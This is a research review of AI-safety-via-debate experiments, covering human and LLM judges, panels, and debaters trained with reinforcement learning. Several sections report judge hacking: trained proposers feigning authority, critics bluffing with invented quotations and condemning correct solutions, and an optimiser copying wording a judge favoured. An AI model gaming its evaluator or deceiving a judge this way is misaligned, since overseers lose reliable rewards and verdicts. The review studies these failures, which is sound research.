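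People's accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate helped both people with mainstream views and the other group by about seven points. The larger figure in the abstract for people with mainstream views, 15.2 points, is debate's lead over consultancy, and half of it arose because consultancy made these people less accurate.

The comparison with consultancy also has a flaw, because the debate judges were more practised and probably better. The consultancies came first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is more reliable, because it compares the same people's answers to the same claims.

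Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and people with mainstream views 64.2%, so the sceptics' beliefs mattered little for these claims. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether debate can overcome false beliefs about a subject, though it does show that debate can help people who hold them.

LLM judges then went through the same claims. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debates and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 70.7%, so both were about as accurate as people. GPT-4o and the human judges gave the same verdict in 67.9% of debates, which sounds like a fair amount of agreement. But two judges who are each right 70% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of claims and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They will agree on 58% without having anything in common except their accuracy. (Kappa would start from a lower baseline, about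 50% if both judges call half the claims true, because it takes no account of the correct answers.)

The actual agreement was ten points higher than it would have been if their errors were unrelated, so people and the model did share some errors. If the two accuracy figures apply to the same debates, both judges were wrong in about 14% of them, and the model was wrong in about 47% of the debates that the person got wrong, compared with 30% if their errors were unrelated. A judge's questions affect the later speeches, so the model may have read a somewhat different debate from the person's, which alone would lower their agreement.

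#### Judges with a human persona

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas modelled on their participants, each with an age, education, political position and beliefs about the pandemic. Accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's persona. But the model's verdicts matched people's 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than without personas. That is only about five points more than would be expected from their accuracies if the model's errors were unrelated to people's.

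It's hard to say why a persona should help, especially since about half of the personas held sceptical views. GPT-4o was also judging copies of itself, and it was scored only after the debates, so the scores don't show how much of its accuracy came from the debates. Rahman and colleagues see judges with personas as promising supervisors for advanced AI. They may be right, but these judges were no better than the plain model at standing in for particular people.

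### A hundred disputes about science and technology

Carro and colleagues linked beliefs to questions much more closely. They chose ten developments that are real but not widely known, including controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten disputes about each. Each topic has a true general view and a false one, and each dispute pairs a true statement with a false statement that fits the false view. For instance, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to believe that the United States merely funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that it banned such flights. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no specialists checked them.

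Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each dispute. Each had to argue in line with the general view behind its statement, which kept the two from converging. The judges were 507 people, each in one of five conditions, and a range of language models.

The best-known result, the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 of those people. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so tossing a coin after the debate would also have improved their accuracy. Coin tosses would be at least 57.6% accurate on 92 disputes about 9% of the time, so the group's final accuracy alone is weak evidence that they could tell which side was right.

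Two other groups read the same kind of debates and answered alone before discussing them with others. Including them brings the sample to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The gain is ten points, compared with sixteen without these groups, but the final score is now clearly better than guessing.

Consultancy did not improve accuracy. The 80 people who heard only one side went from 51.3% to 48.8% correct, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate raised confidence by about ten points, but it also raised accuracy.

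Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different dispute on the same topic as the one they had read about. These people scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the dispute they had answered before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but it may not have, because the data are compatible with a score anywhere from 49% to 67%.

#### How much room each judge had

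The study's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker AI models, which do not. The table compares the 324 people with five commercial models that had no assigned belief. The last two columns are calculated from the number of judges who switched in each direction.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Share of wrong answers corrected | Share of right answers lost |
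|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant (p = 0.044), though Claude Sonnet 4's fall comes close (p = 0.068). People did far better than any of the models on change in accuracy, but the models began with few errors to correct and many right answers to lose, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10 of its 16 errors but ended slightly less accurate because it also lost 11 of its 180 right answers.

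Four of the five models corrected about the same share of their errors as people did, or more, and all five kept a larger share of their right answers. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which corrected few of its errors and still lost a fair number of right answers. These shares are rough, since some rest on fewer than 20 errors and each debate counts twice, once in each order, but they are enough to show that the contrast in the title depends a lot on the judges' initial answers.

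The wording of the prompts may have affected the models too. The first question calls for an immediate answer and confidence score, whereas the printed prompt for a single judge's final decision calls for step-by-step reasoning, which could raise accuracy even if the debate doesn't help. The same prompt includes an instruction not to rely on general knowledge. If the models without an assigned belief received that wording, some may have given up correct answers to follow the instruction. The human participants had to promise not to look anything up, which is a much weaker restriction.

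A lack of room to improve can't explain the results for the three small open-weight models, which all became less accurate after reading the debates. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's fall was significant. Most of Gemma's loss came from a bias towards the side that argued first, which it chose about 70% of the time. It was right in 67.7% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and in 27.3% when that argument came second. Even when the true side came first, Gemma was slightly less accurate than before reading the debate.

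Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that these results fit the pattern in which a moderate skill gap between judge and debaters works best. Claude Sonnet 4 was perhaps too close to the debaters in skill, and Gemma too weak to follow them. But people benefited even though, by the researchers' own reckoning, they presumably had the largest gap. People and small models evidently differ in more than the size of that gap.

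### Giving a model a false belief

Because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, Carro and colleagues also assigned them beliefs. The simplest method was to add a sentence to the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before anything else. The sentence stated a general view of the topic and instructed the judge to answer from that perspective. The view was true in half of the runs and false in the other half. The method usually worked, since judges given a false view chose the false statement before the debate 83% of the time.

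| Judge | False belief, before and after the debate | True belief, before and after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.7% → 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% → 20.2% | 97.0% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% → 26.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% → 7.6% | 99.0% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% → 8.1% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% → 5.6% | 86.4% → 99.5% |

The human figures are for the 92 people who judged alone, whose beliefs were their own. Those with a false belief improved the most, although they still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one. Because this group had only 45 people, its gain isn't significant by itself. Among the models with a false belief, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o clearly improved. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 gave fewer right answers after the debate than before it.

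This result may reflect the prompt rather than a serious weakness in LLM judges. The judge is told to stay in character and ignore its general knowledge, but also to change its mind if the debate gives strong enough reasons. A model that gives the wrong answer may therefore be following instructions, unlike a person who actually holds the false belief. GPT-5.2 was the only model that improved significantly when it had no assigned belief, and with a false one it lost more accuracy than any other model in the table. Its improvement without an assigned belief suggests that it could follow the arguments, so it probably treated the false belief as a role and searched the debate for points that fit.

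Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when it was assigned a false belief, and fell from 92% to 75% when it was assigned a true one. The consultant moved the judge towards the side the consultant argued for, whether that side was right or wrong. In a debate, both sides supplied arguments, and the judge could pick the ones that fitted its assigned view.

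#### Changing the model instead of the prompt

For the three small models, Carro and colleagues also tried a method called persona capping, which acts on the model's internal calculations. At each layer of its network, a language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers recorded these numbers while the model answered in character, for example as an anxious flyer who distrusts bold scientific announcements, and again while it answered as an ordinary assistant. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction v that stands for the character. In eight neighbouring layers they then replaced h with

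h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points in the character's direction and τ is a threshold. If ⟨h, v⟩ is already at least τ, the subtracted term is zero and nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula raises it to exactly τ. Suppose τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 3. The minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the value up to 5.

Capping could in principle produce something closer to a belief than to an instruction, but it had a weaker effect than the prompt. With capping alone, the small models chose the statement that fitted the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% to 79% for the methods that included the prompt. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the three models' accuracy with either kind of method, and Qwen2.5-7B became significantly less accurate whenever the belief was in the prompt.

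### Several judges instead of one

Like repeated votes from a single model, a panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right with probability p, independently of one another, reach a correct majority with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority vote is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term covers the case in which all three are right, and the second covers the three cases in which exactly two are. The result is 78.4% for p = 0.7 but only 35.2% for p = 0.4, so when judges are usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often than a single judge. This reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *When Consensus Acquits* points out that the standard theory assumes that the judges' information is independent given the truth and that their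 votes reflect that information.

Carro and colleagues tested group voting by combining verdicts that 216 people had already given individually. They sorted these people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant with both methods.

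These gains combine the effects of debate and voting, because the groups voted both before and after reading. Voting alone had a smaller effect. Individuals in the three conditions that supplied the groups were right 58.6% of the time after a debate, and the majority did about four percentage points better. The formula predicts 62.8% for three such judges, almost exactly what the groups scored. With only 72 groups, though, a four-point difference could also be due to chance.

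Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy further. In one condition, 127 people talked in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes after the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from about 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the debate with two language models arguing for opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which isn't significant.

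#### Panels of models

The LLM panels had three or seven members. None of the voting panels improved significantly after a debate. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.5% to 53.8% by majority vote, and seven copies from 52.5% to 56.3%.

The design made a large gain unlikely. Carro and colleagues assigned each judge a belief, and in half of the three-judge panels, two judges held the false one. After the debate, the vote was right 95.5% of the time when two judges held the true belief and 12.1% of the time when two held the false one, an average of 53.8%. The vote mostly matched the majority's assigned belief. The result shows that a vote can't correct an error that most of the judges share, but it doesn't show how a panel would do if the models kept their own views.

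Three rounds of discussion helped only mixed panels, whose members were drawn from five models and had different demographic personas. Panels of seven mixed judges scored 58.3% after the debate and 64.3% after the discussion, a significant gain. Panels of three mixed judges improved from 59.5% to 63.1%, but this wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Because the mixed panels varied both models and personas, either could be responsible for the gains.

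Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when they had to agree on an answer than when they voted. When they had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, mainly because panels with a majority for the true view switched to wrong answers. Under this requirement, 53.8% of judges in the minority changed sides, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. Without it, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%.

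The abstract suggests that wrong positions could be more persuasive than right ones in such panels. In panels of three copies of Claude with no consensus requirement, outvoted judges gave way more often when they held the true view (29.3%) than when they held the false one (21.1%), but the difference isn't significant. The judges had also been instructed to hold their beliefs, so the result is weak evidence about whether falsehood is persuasive.

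#### A jury against a debater who looks for weak spots

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a theoretical case for juries that depends less on average accuracy. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. A recursive debate narrows the dispute round by round, so a dishonest debater could win by steering it towards such an error, as in the example of the outdated documentation. A diverse jury may reduce that risk, according to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument.

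Suppose each of three judges always gets a fixed tenth of all possible claims wrong, and that tenth may differ between judges. A single judge is then 90% accurate on claims picked at random, but a debater who can steer the dispute to a claim in that judge's bad tenth wins every time. If the three bad tenths don't overlap, at most one judge is wrong about any claim, so the majority is always right. If all three judges have the same bad tenth, the jury is as easy to beat as one judge, and adding more judges with the same bad tenth doesn't help.

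This is why Voudouris and colleagues emphasize the worst case over the claims a debater can reach. Carro and colleagues tested their panels on an easier case, since their debaters defended fixed statements and couldn't look for a claim that the jury would misjudge. The improvement in mixed panels is consistent with the theory, but it came from discussion. Carro and colleagues didn't try voting with mixed panels, which would test the argument most directly.

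### Rhetoric that works on people

People can also misjudge a debate when they have no prior belief to defend. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues had language models debate four detective stories. One side accused the true culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four devices: anchoring (exploiting the tendency to cling to whatever one hears first), logical fallacies, jargon or greater length.

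A total of 369 people each judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit. Liu and colleagues set Y to 1 if a person chose side A, and X to +1 if A used a device, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did. They then fitted

logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The effect they report is ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)], where σ converts log-odds back into a probability. This is half the difference between A's chance of winning when A uses the device and its chance when B does. It came to 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half of its debates would therefore win about 59% with such rhetoric and about 41% against it.

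The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was significant on its own. The longer speeches also gave an extra supporting reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate persuasion.

The 8.6 points come from debates that Liu and colleagues had screened with LLM judges. Six language models judged each manipulated debate and its plain version before any participant saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it. Otherwise they generated a new one. The participants therefore read rhetoric that had already worked on an LLM judge, and ordinary jargon or padding may affect people less. The result also hints that people and LLM judges share some weaknesses, but it can't establish this because participants never saw the debates that had failed to move the models.

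Participants were right only a little more than half the time overall. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side, the one accusing the real culprit, spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a position bias, which would mean that people share Gemma's bias. But each story had a fixed speaking order. The correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier to solve.

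Recognising the rhetoric may help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among the 242 who explained their verdict, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Both results are correlations and may not be causal. More careful readers could be better at both spotting rhetoric and solving the case, and people may be quicker to notice bias in the side they have rejected.

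### Human verdicts as the standard

The UK AI Security Institute treats errors like these as a research problem. *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, warns that people's preconceptions, limited attention and flawed reasoning can introduce systematic errors into the signals used to train models. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement first among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

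Human verdicts are a poor measure of a judge's accuracy when the correct answer is available. A model that always agreed with the 324 people in the study by Carro and colleagues would be right on 58.6% of the disputes, while GPT-5.2 was right on 90.4%. If GPT-5.2's errors were independent of theirs, it would agree with them only about 57% of the time and would be right in almost nine out of ten disagreements. Scoring it by agreement would count those correct answers as mistakes.

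The answer also depends on which people the model is compared with. The participants in all three studies were members of the public recruited online, and many of them read short speeches on an unfamiliar subject. Khan and colleagues trained and tested their human judges, who could also rely on verified quotations, and these judges did far better. A model could easily beat the online recruits and still lose to the trained judges.

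A model used in place of human supervisors, though, has to reproduce their errors too, so one that can already answer the question without the debate is a bad substitute for a person who can't. This problem will probably grow, since newer models can answer more of the questions that researchers can write. A fair comparison needs disputes on which people and models do about equally badly before reading the debate, and it should count separately how many wrong answers each judge corrects and how many right ones it abandons.

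## What happens when debaters are trained to win the verdict

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from debaters that were not trained to beat the judge they faced. A model rewarded for every verdict it wins learns to write more of whatever wins. This includes judge hacking, which means making arguments that win only because the judge makes a mistake.

This can happen even with a good judge. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. The judge scores right answers at 0.9 and nearly all wrong ones at 0.2, but one answer in 50 contains a kind of mistake that the judge scores at 0.99. On ordinary answers, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by only two percentage points. But if the model writes 50 answers and the one with the highest score is kept, the chosen answer is wrong whenever at least one of the 50 contains that mistake, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).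 With 200 answers and the same judge, the chosen answer is wrong 98% of the time.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case in which an automatic optimiser discovered, without any hint, that a judge was sensitive to certain wording, and raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating that wording. Nobody could have distinguished this from a real improvement by the score alone. Better instructions to the judge may not help, because some of these errors concern the content of an answer. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models trained by self-play produce such errors, and prompting the judge to recompute the answer doesn't remove them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the judge on new human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

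In a debate, the opponent may expose such mistakes, but it wants to win too and can exploit the same judge.

### Picking the most persuasive draft

In 2024, Khan and colleagues optimized debaters for persuasiveness without training them. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some used the most persuasive of several drafts, and others revised their drafts after criticism. The researchers ran a tournament to give each debater an Elo rating for persuasiveness, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Debaters did better when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating.

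In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. Let w_R be the share of sessions that a consultant wins when it defends the right answer, and w_W the share it wins when it defends the wrong one. With half the sessions of each kind,

judge accuracy = ½(w_R + 1 − w_W).

Accuracy therefore falls whenever persuasion adds more wins for wrong answers than for right ones. If the win rate for right answers (w_R) rises from 80% to 95% and the win rate for wrong answers (w_W) rises from 40% to 80%, accuracy drops from 70% to 57.5%. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so the models had more room to improve when arguing for wrong answers. The debaters came from the same models, so having an opponent presumably explains why accuracy rose in debate.

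The trend in debate also appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges, even though GPT-4-Turbo had chosen the drafts. The debaters were therefore not just exploiting one model's quirks. But persuasiveness depended more on the debater's underlying model than on the selection of drafts, so part of the trend comes from comparing good models with poor ones. Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous among the GPT-4-level debaters alone.

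### The first gains from training

Training can make a rare tactic common, whereas selection can only choose among speeches that a model already writes occasionally. An attempt to train debaters at Anthropic in 2023 produced no significant gain in judge accuracy. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues found a significant gain when they trained a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, to debate about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read.

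The model debated itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the debate continued separately from each. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the branches that followed from it. Arnesen and colleagues then used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Standard DPO records only which text is better. Their variant also used the size of the difference, with a target preference of

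P = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, σ converts a number into a probability, and γ was 7 for debate. If one speech earns 0.8 and the other 0.6, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. Two nearly equal speeches get a target close to 50%, so the model doesn't learn much from a trivial difference.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the original version sided with a consultant 72% of the time. After two iterations of training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debater's training did not use the correct answers. Training also raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

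After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had the arguments judged by GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. Its win rates correlated with the original judge's at 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants. The consultant had apparently learned what persuaded one particular judge. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small model and a short training run, which may have ended before any serious hacking could begin.

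### A judge under heavier pressure

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a much stronger model for longer. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) uses a language model's verdicts as the reward. Their debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The debater started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

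In the baseline, the model proposed a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic replied to the solution before the judge decided. The same model played both roles with different prompts, and the critic's reward was one minus the proposer's. In either role, the model could reason privately before writing. In a third version, an answer checker replaced the judge, to estimate how well the model could do with a perfect reward. The debate and baseline runs used the correct answers only for measurement.

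#### Measuring the damage to the judge

Their main measure of the judge is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it approves, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is correct, around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

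Suppose that early in training, 60 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 54 of those and 8 of the 40 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.71. Later, 70 answers are right, and the judge approves 69 of those and 27 of the 30 wrong ones. The share of approved answers, which is the model's reward, has risen from 62% to 96%, while the share of right answers has risen by only ten points. The judge's MCC has fallen to 0.20. Its plain accuracy is still 72%, but it would score 70% by approving every answer.

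The MCC also falls when a critic fools the judge into rejecting right answers, so it can help detect hacking by either side. A drop isn't proof of hacking by itself, since a judge may do worse because the mistakes that remain late in training are harder to spot. The evidence is much stronger when the reward keeps rising while the proposer's accuracy falls.

Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC steadily fell. The proposer had learned to sound authoritative and to write as if a favourable verdict already existed. One such habit appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of declining.

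| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic raised the peak by 2.1 points, and the answer checker raised it by 4.7. The performance gap recovered, with the no-critic runs as the floor and the answer checker as the ceiling, is therefore

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

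This percentage is uncertain because the gap is small and the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

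They rightly consider the absence of a collapse more important than the two points. An experimenter with an answer key can stop training when accuracy peaks, but one without a key sees only the reward, which rises as the hacking gets worse.

Some of the stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A baseline run at the same slower rate would show how much this matters. Slower training probably doesn't explain all of it, though, because comparisons between successive versions suggested that both proposer and critic had mostly stopped improving after about 40% of the training, and accuracy held up after that.

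#### Why tricks spread faster than mathematics

The model got far more reward on its training problems than on new ones when the reward came from the answer checker, but the gap was much smaller when it came from the judge. These gaps differed even more when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems. They suggest that the judge makes similar errors on every problem, whereas a mathematical technique may help with only a few. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few misjudged examples and use it on any problem.

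Two other attempts to prevent hacking failed. In one, the judge chose between two solutions, and the proposer learned to exploit this setup even faster. The other required numbered steps of limited length, which lowered the peak and ended in worse hacking.

### What the word limit made possible

The good results depended on a word limit for the critic, set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. The critic lost reward in proportion to any excess, but its private reasoning had no limit. In preliminary runs without the word limit, the critic wrote at increasing length and soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's bias toward length. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues (2026) report in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

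If the critic always wins, the proposer has nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of different attempts, and if the judge rejects every answer, a right answer gets the same reward as a wrong one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. Protecting the judge took both an opponent and a word limit, and the researchers had to find the limit by trial and error. The limit can also keep a debater from explaining a subtle mistake, which can take more than 150 words.

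Even with the limit, the critic behaved badly. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, although its usual prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used emphasis in place of argument.

Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues are not very worried about this, because they would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. In their view, the critic may lie as long as the pressure makes that answer more reliable. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to train a proposer, but it would be a poor one for anyone who wants to read the debates and rely on the verdicts.

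In a separate test, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers available. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, so its knowledge was not the only bottleneck. They think the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

### A weaker judge and one more speech

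To test a larger skill gap, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline, but the weakened judge was still much less robust than the normal one. Adding a rebuttal, in which the proposer answered the critic, helped further. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge with a critic alone.

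Even with the rebuttal, the judge's MCC started below its normal level and then declined about as fast as the normal judge's had with a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues infer that the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level, though a low level slows learning. With the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage, presumably because the critic had already kept the judge's performance steady.

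Without a rebuttal, the critic relied mainly on bluffing, including invented quotations, and easily swayed the weakened judge. Adding a rebuttal did not make the debates more honest, and the proposer answered in the same aggressive style. But the judge focused more on the mathematics, and the proposer's first answers improved.

The researchers also instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and accuracy recovered to a peak similar to that in ordinary runs, both with and without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a deliberate error. They acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a prompt instruction is much easier to unlearn than a tendency acquired in training.

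### Better answers before a worse judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result from a similar experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in a standard mathematics collection, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. One format had a proposal and a critique, and the other added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic.

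The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, both debate formats did better than training without a critic and worse than training with the true answers. But in the four-speech format, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. It often agreed with the proposer at first and saved its attack for the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when a second copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge.

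The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because the proposer only needs right answers to earn more reward than wrong ones. A judge that approves 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones is a bad judge, but a right answer still earns five times as much reward on average. Over many attempts, the proposer learns to give right answers. This works only while the difference lasts, and the critic is rewarded for eliminating it.

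Wells and colleagues blame two features of their rules. The critic has the last word, and it gains only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has no incentive to be honest. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would make the format robust or just expose another weakness.

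Those two features can't fully explain why the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues went better, because their critic also gained only from rejection and, in the format without a rebuttal, also spoke last. They point instead to the difficulty of the task. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems, and judge and criticise solutions well, before training began. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The model in the Kenton and Janzer experiment still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions, so improving at the real task could earn it as much reward as learning tricks. That experiment also used a more capable model and updated all of its parameters.

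The word limit is another likely cause. A critic with up to 768 tokens per speech can write several times as much as one with 150 words. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues removed their limit, their critic dominated too. The two experiments agree more than their main results suggest, because in both, a critic without a tight word limit learned to fool the judge. Neither experiment isolated the cause, which would require changing one feature at a time. Wells and colleagues also report results from only one random seed, and they had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the format without a critic.

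### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues conclude that the critic has to be trained alongside the proposer. In preliminary runs, they kept the critic fixed, and the results were similar to or worse than those with no critic.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *debate with self play best of n optimization*. They imitated training by selection, which allowed them to put pressure on the proposer and the critic separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model scored every combination. If we rank N solutions by score, with the worst as number 1, the chance that picking the best of n random draws selects number k is

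(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The researchers could therefore increase the pressure by raising n in the formula, without generating new solutions.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their approval rate but lowered their accuracy, a small-scale case of judge hacking. Adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the most damaging critiques worked no better than using ordinary ones, within the margin of error. Adding a rebuttal improved results on programming and visual puzzles but made them worse on formal proofs. On the first two, debate also worked better than giving the proposer extra room to think, so the benefit did not come just from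 a longer text.

Selecting for persuasiveness did help on some questions. On one programming problem, an ordinary critique claimed that a formula was wrong but gave no example to prove it, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique named a case in which the formula wrongly gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero, even though the critique said the correct value was 4 when it is 5. On another problem, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting for persuasiveness made matters worse. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that an untrained critic helps only if it can judge answers better than the judge can.

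A follow-up by the group suggests that extra critiques help mainly through averaging. Scoring a solution against many ordinary critiques is more reliable than scoring it against one, and choosing the harshest critique adds little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

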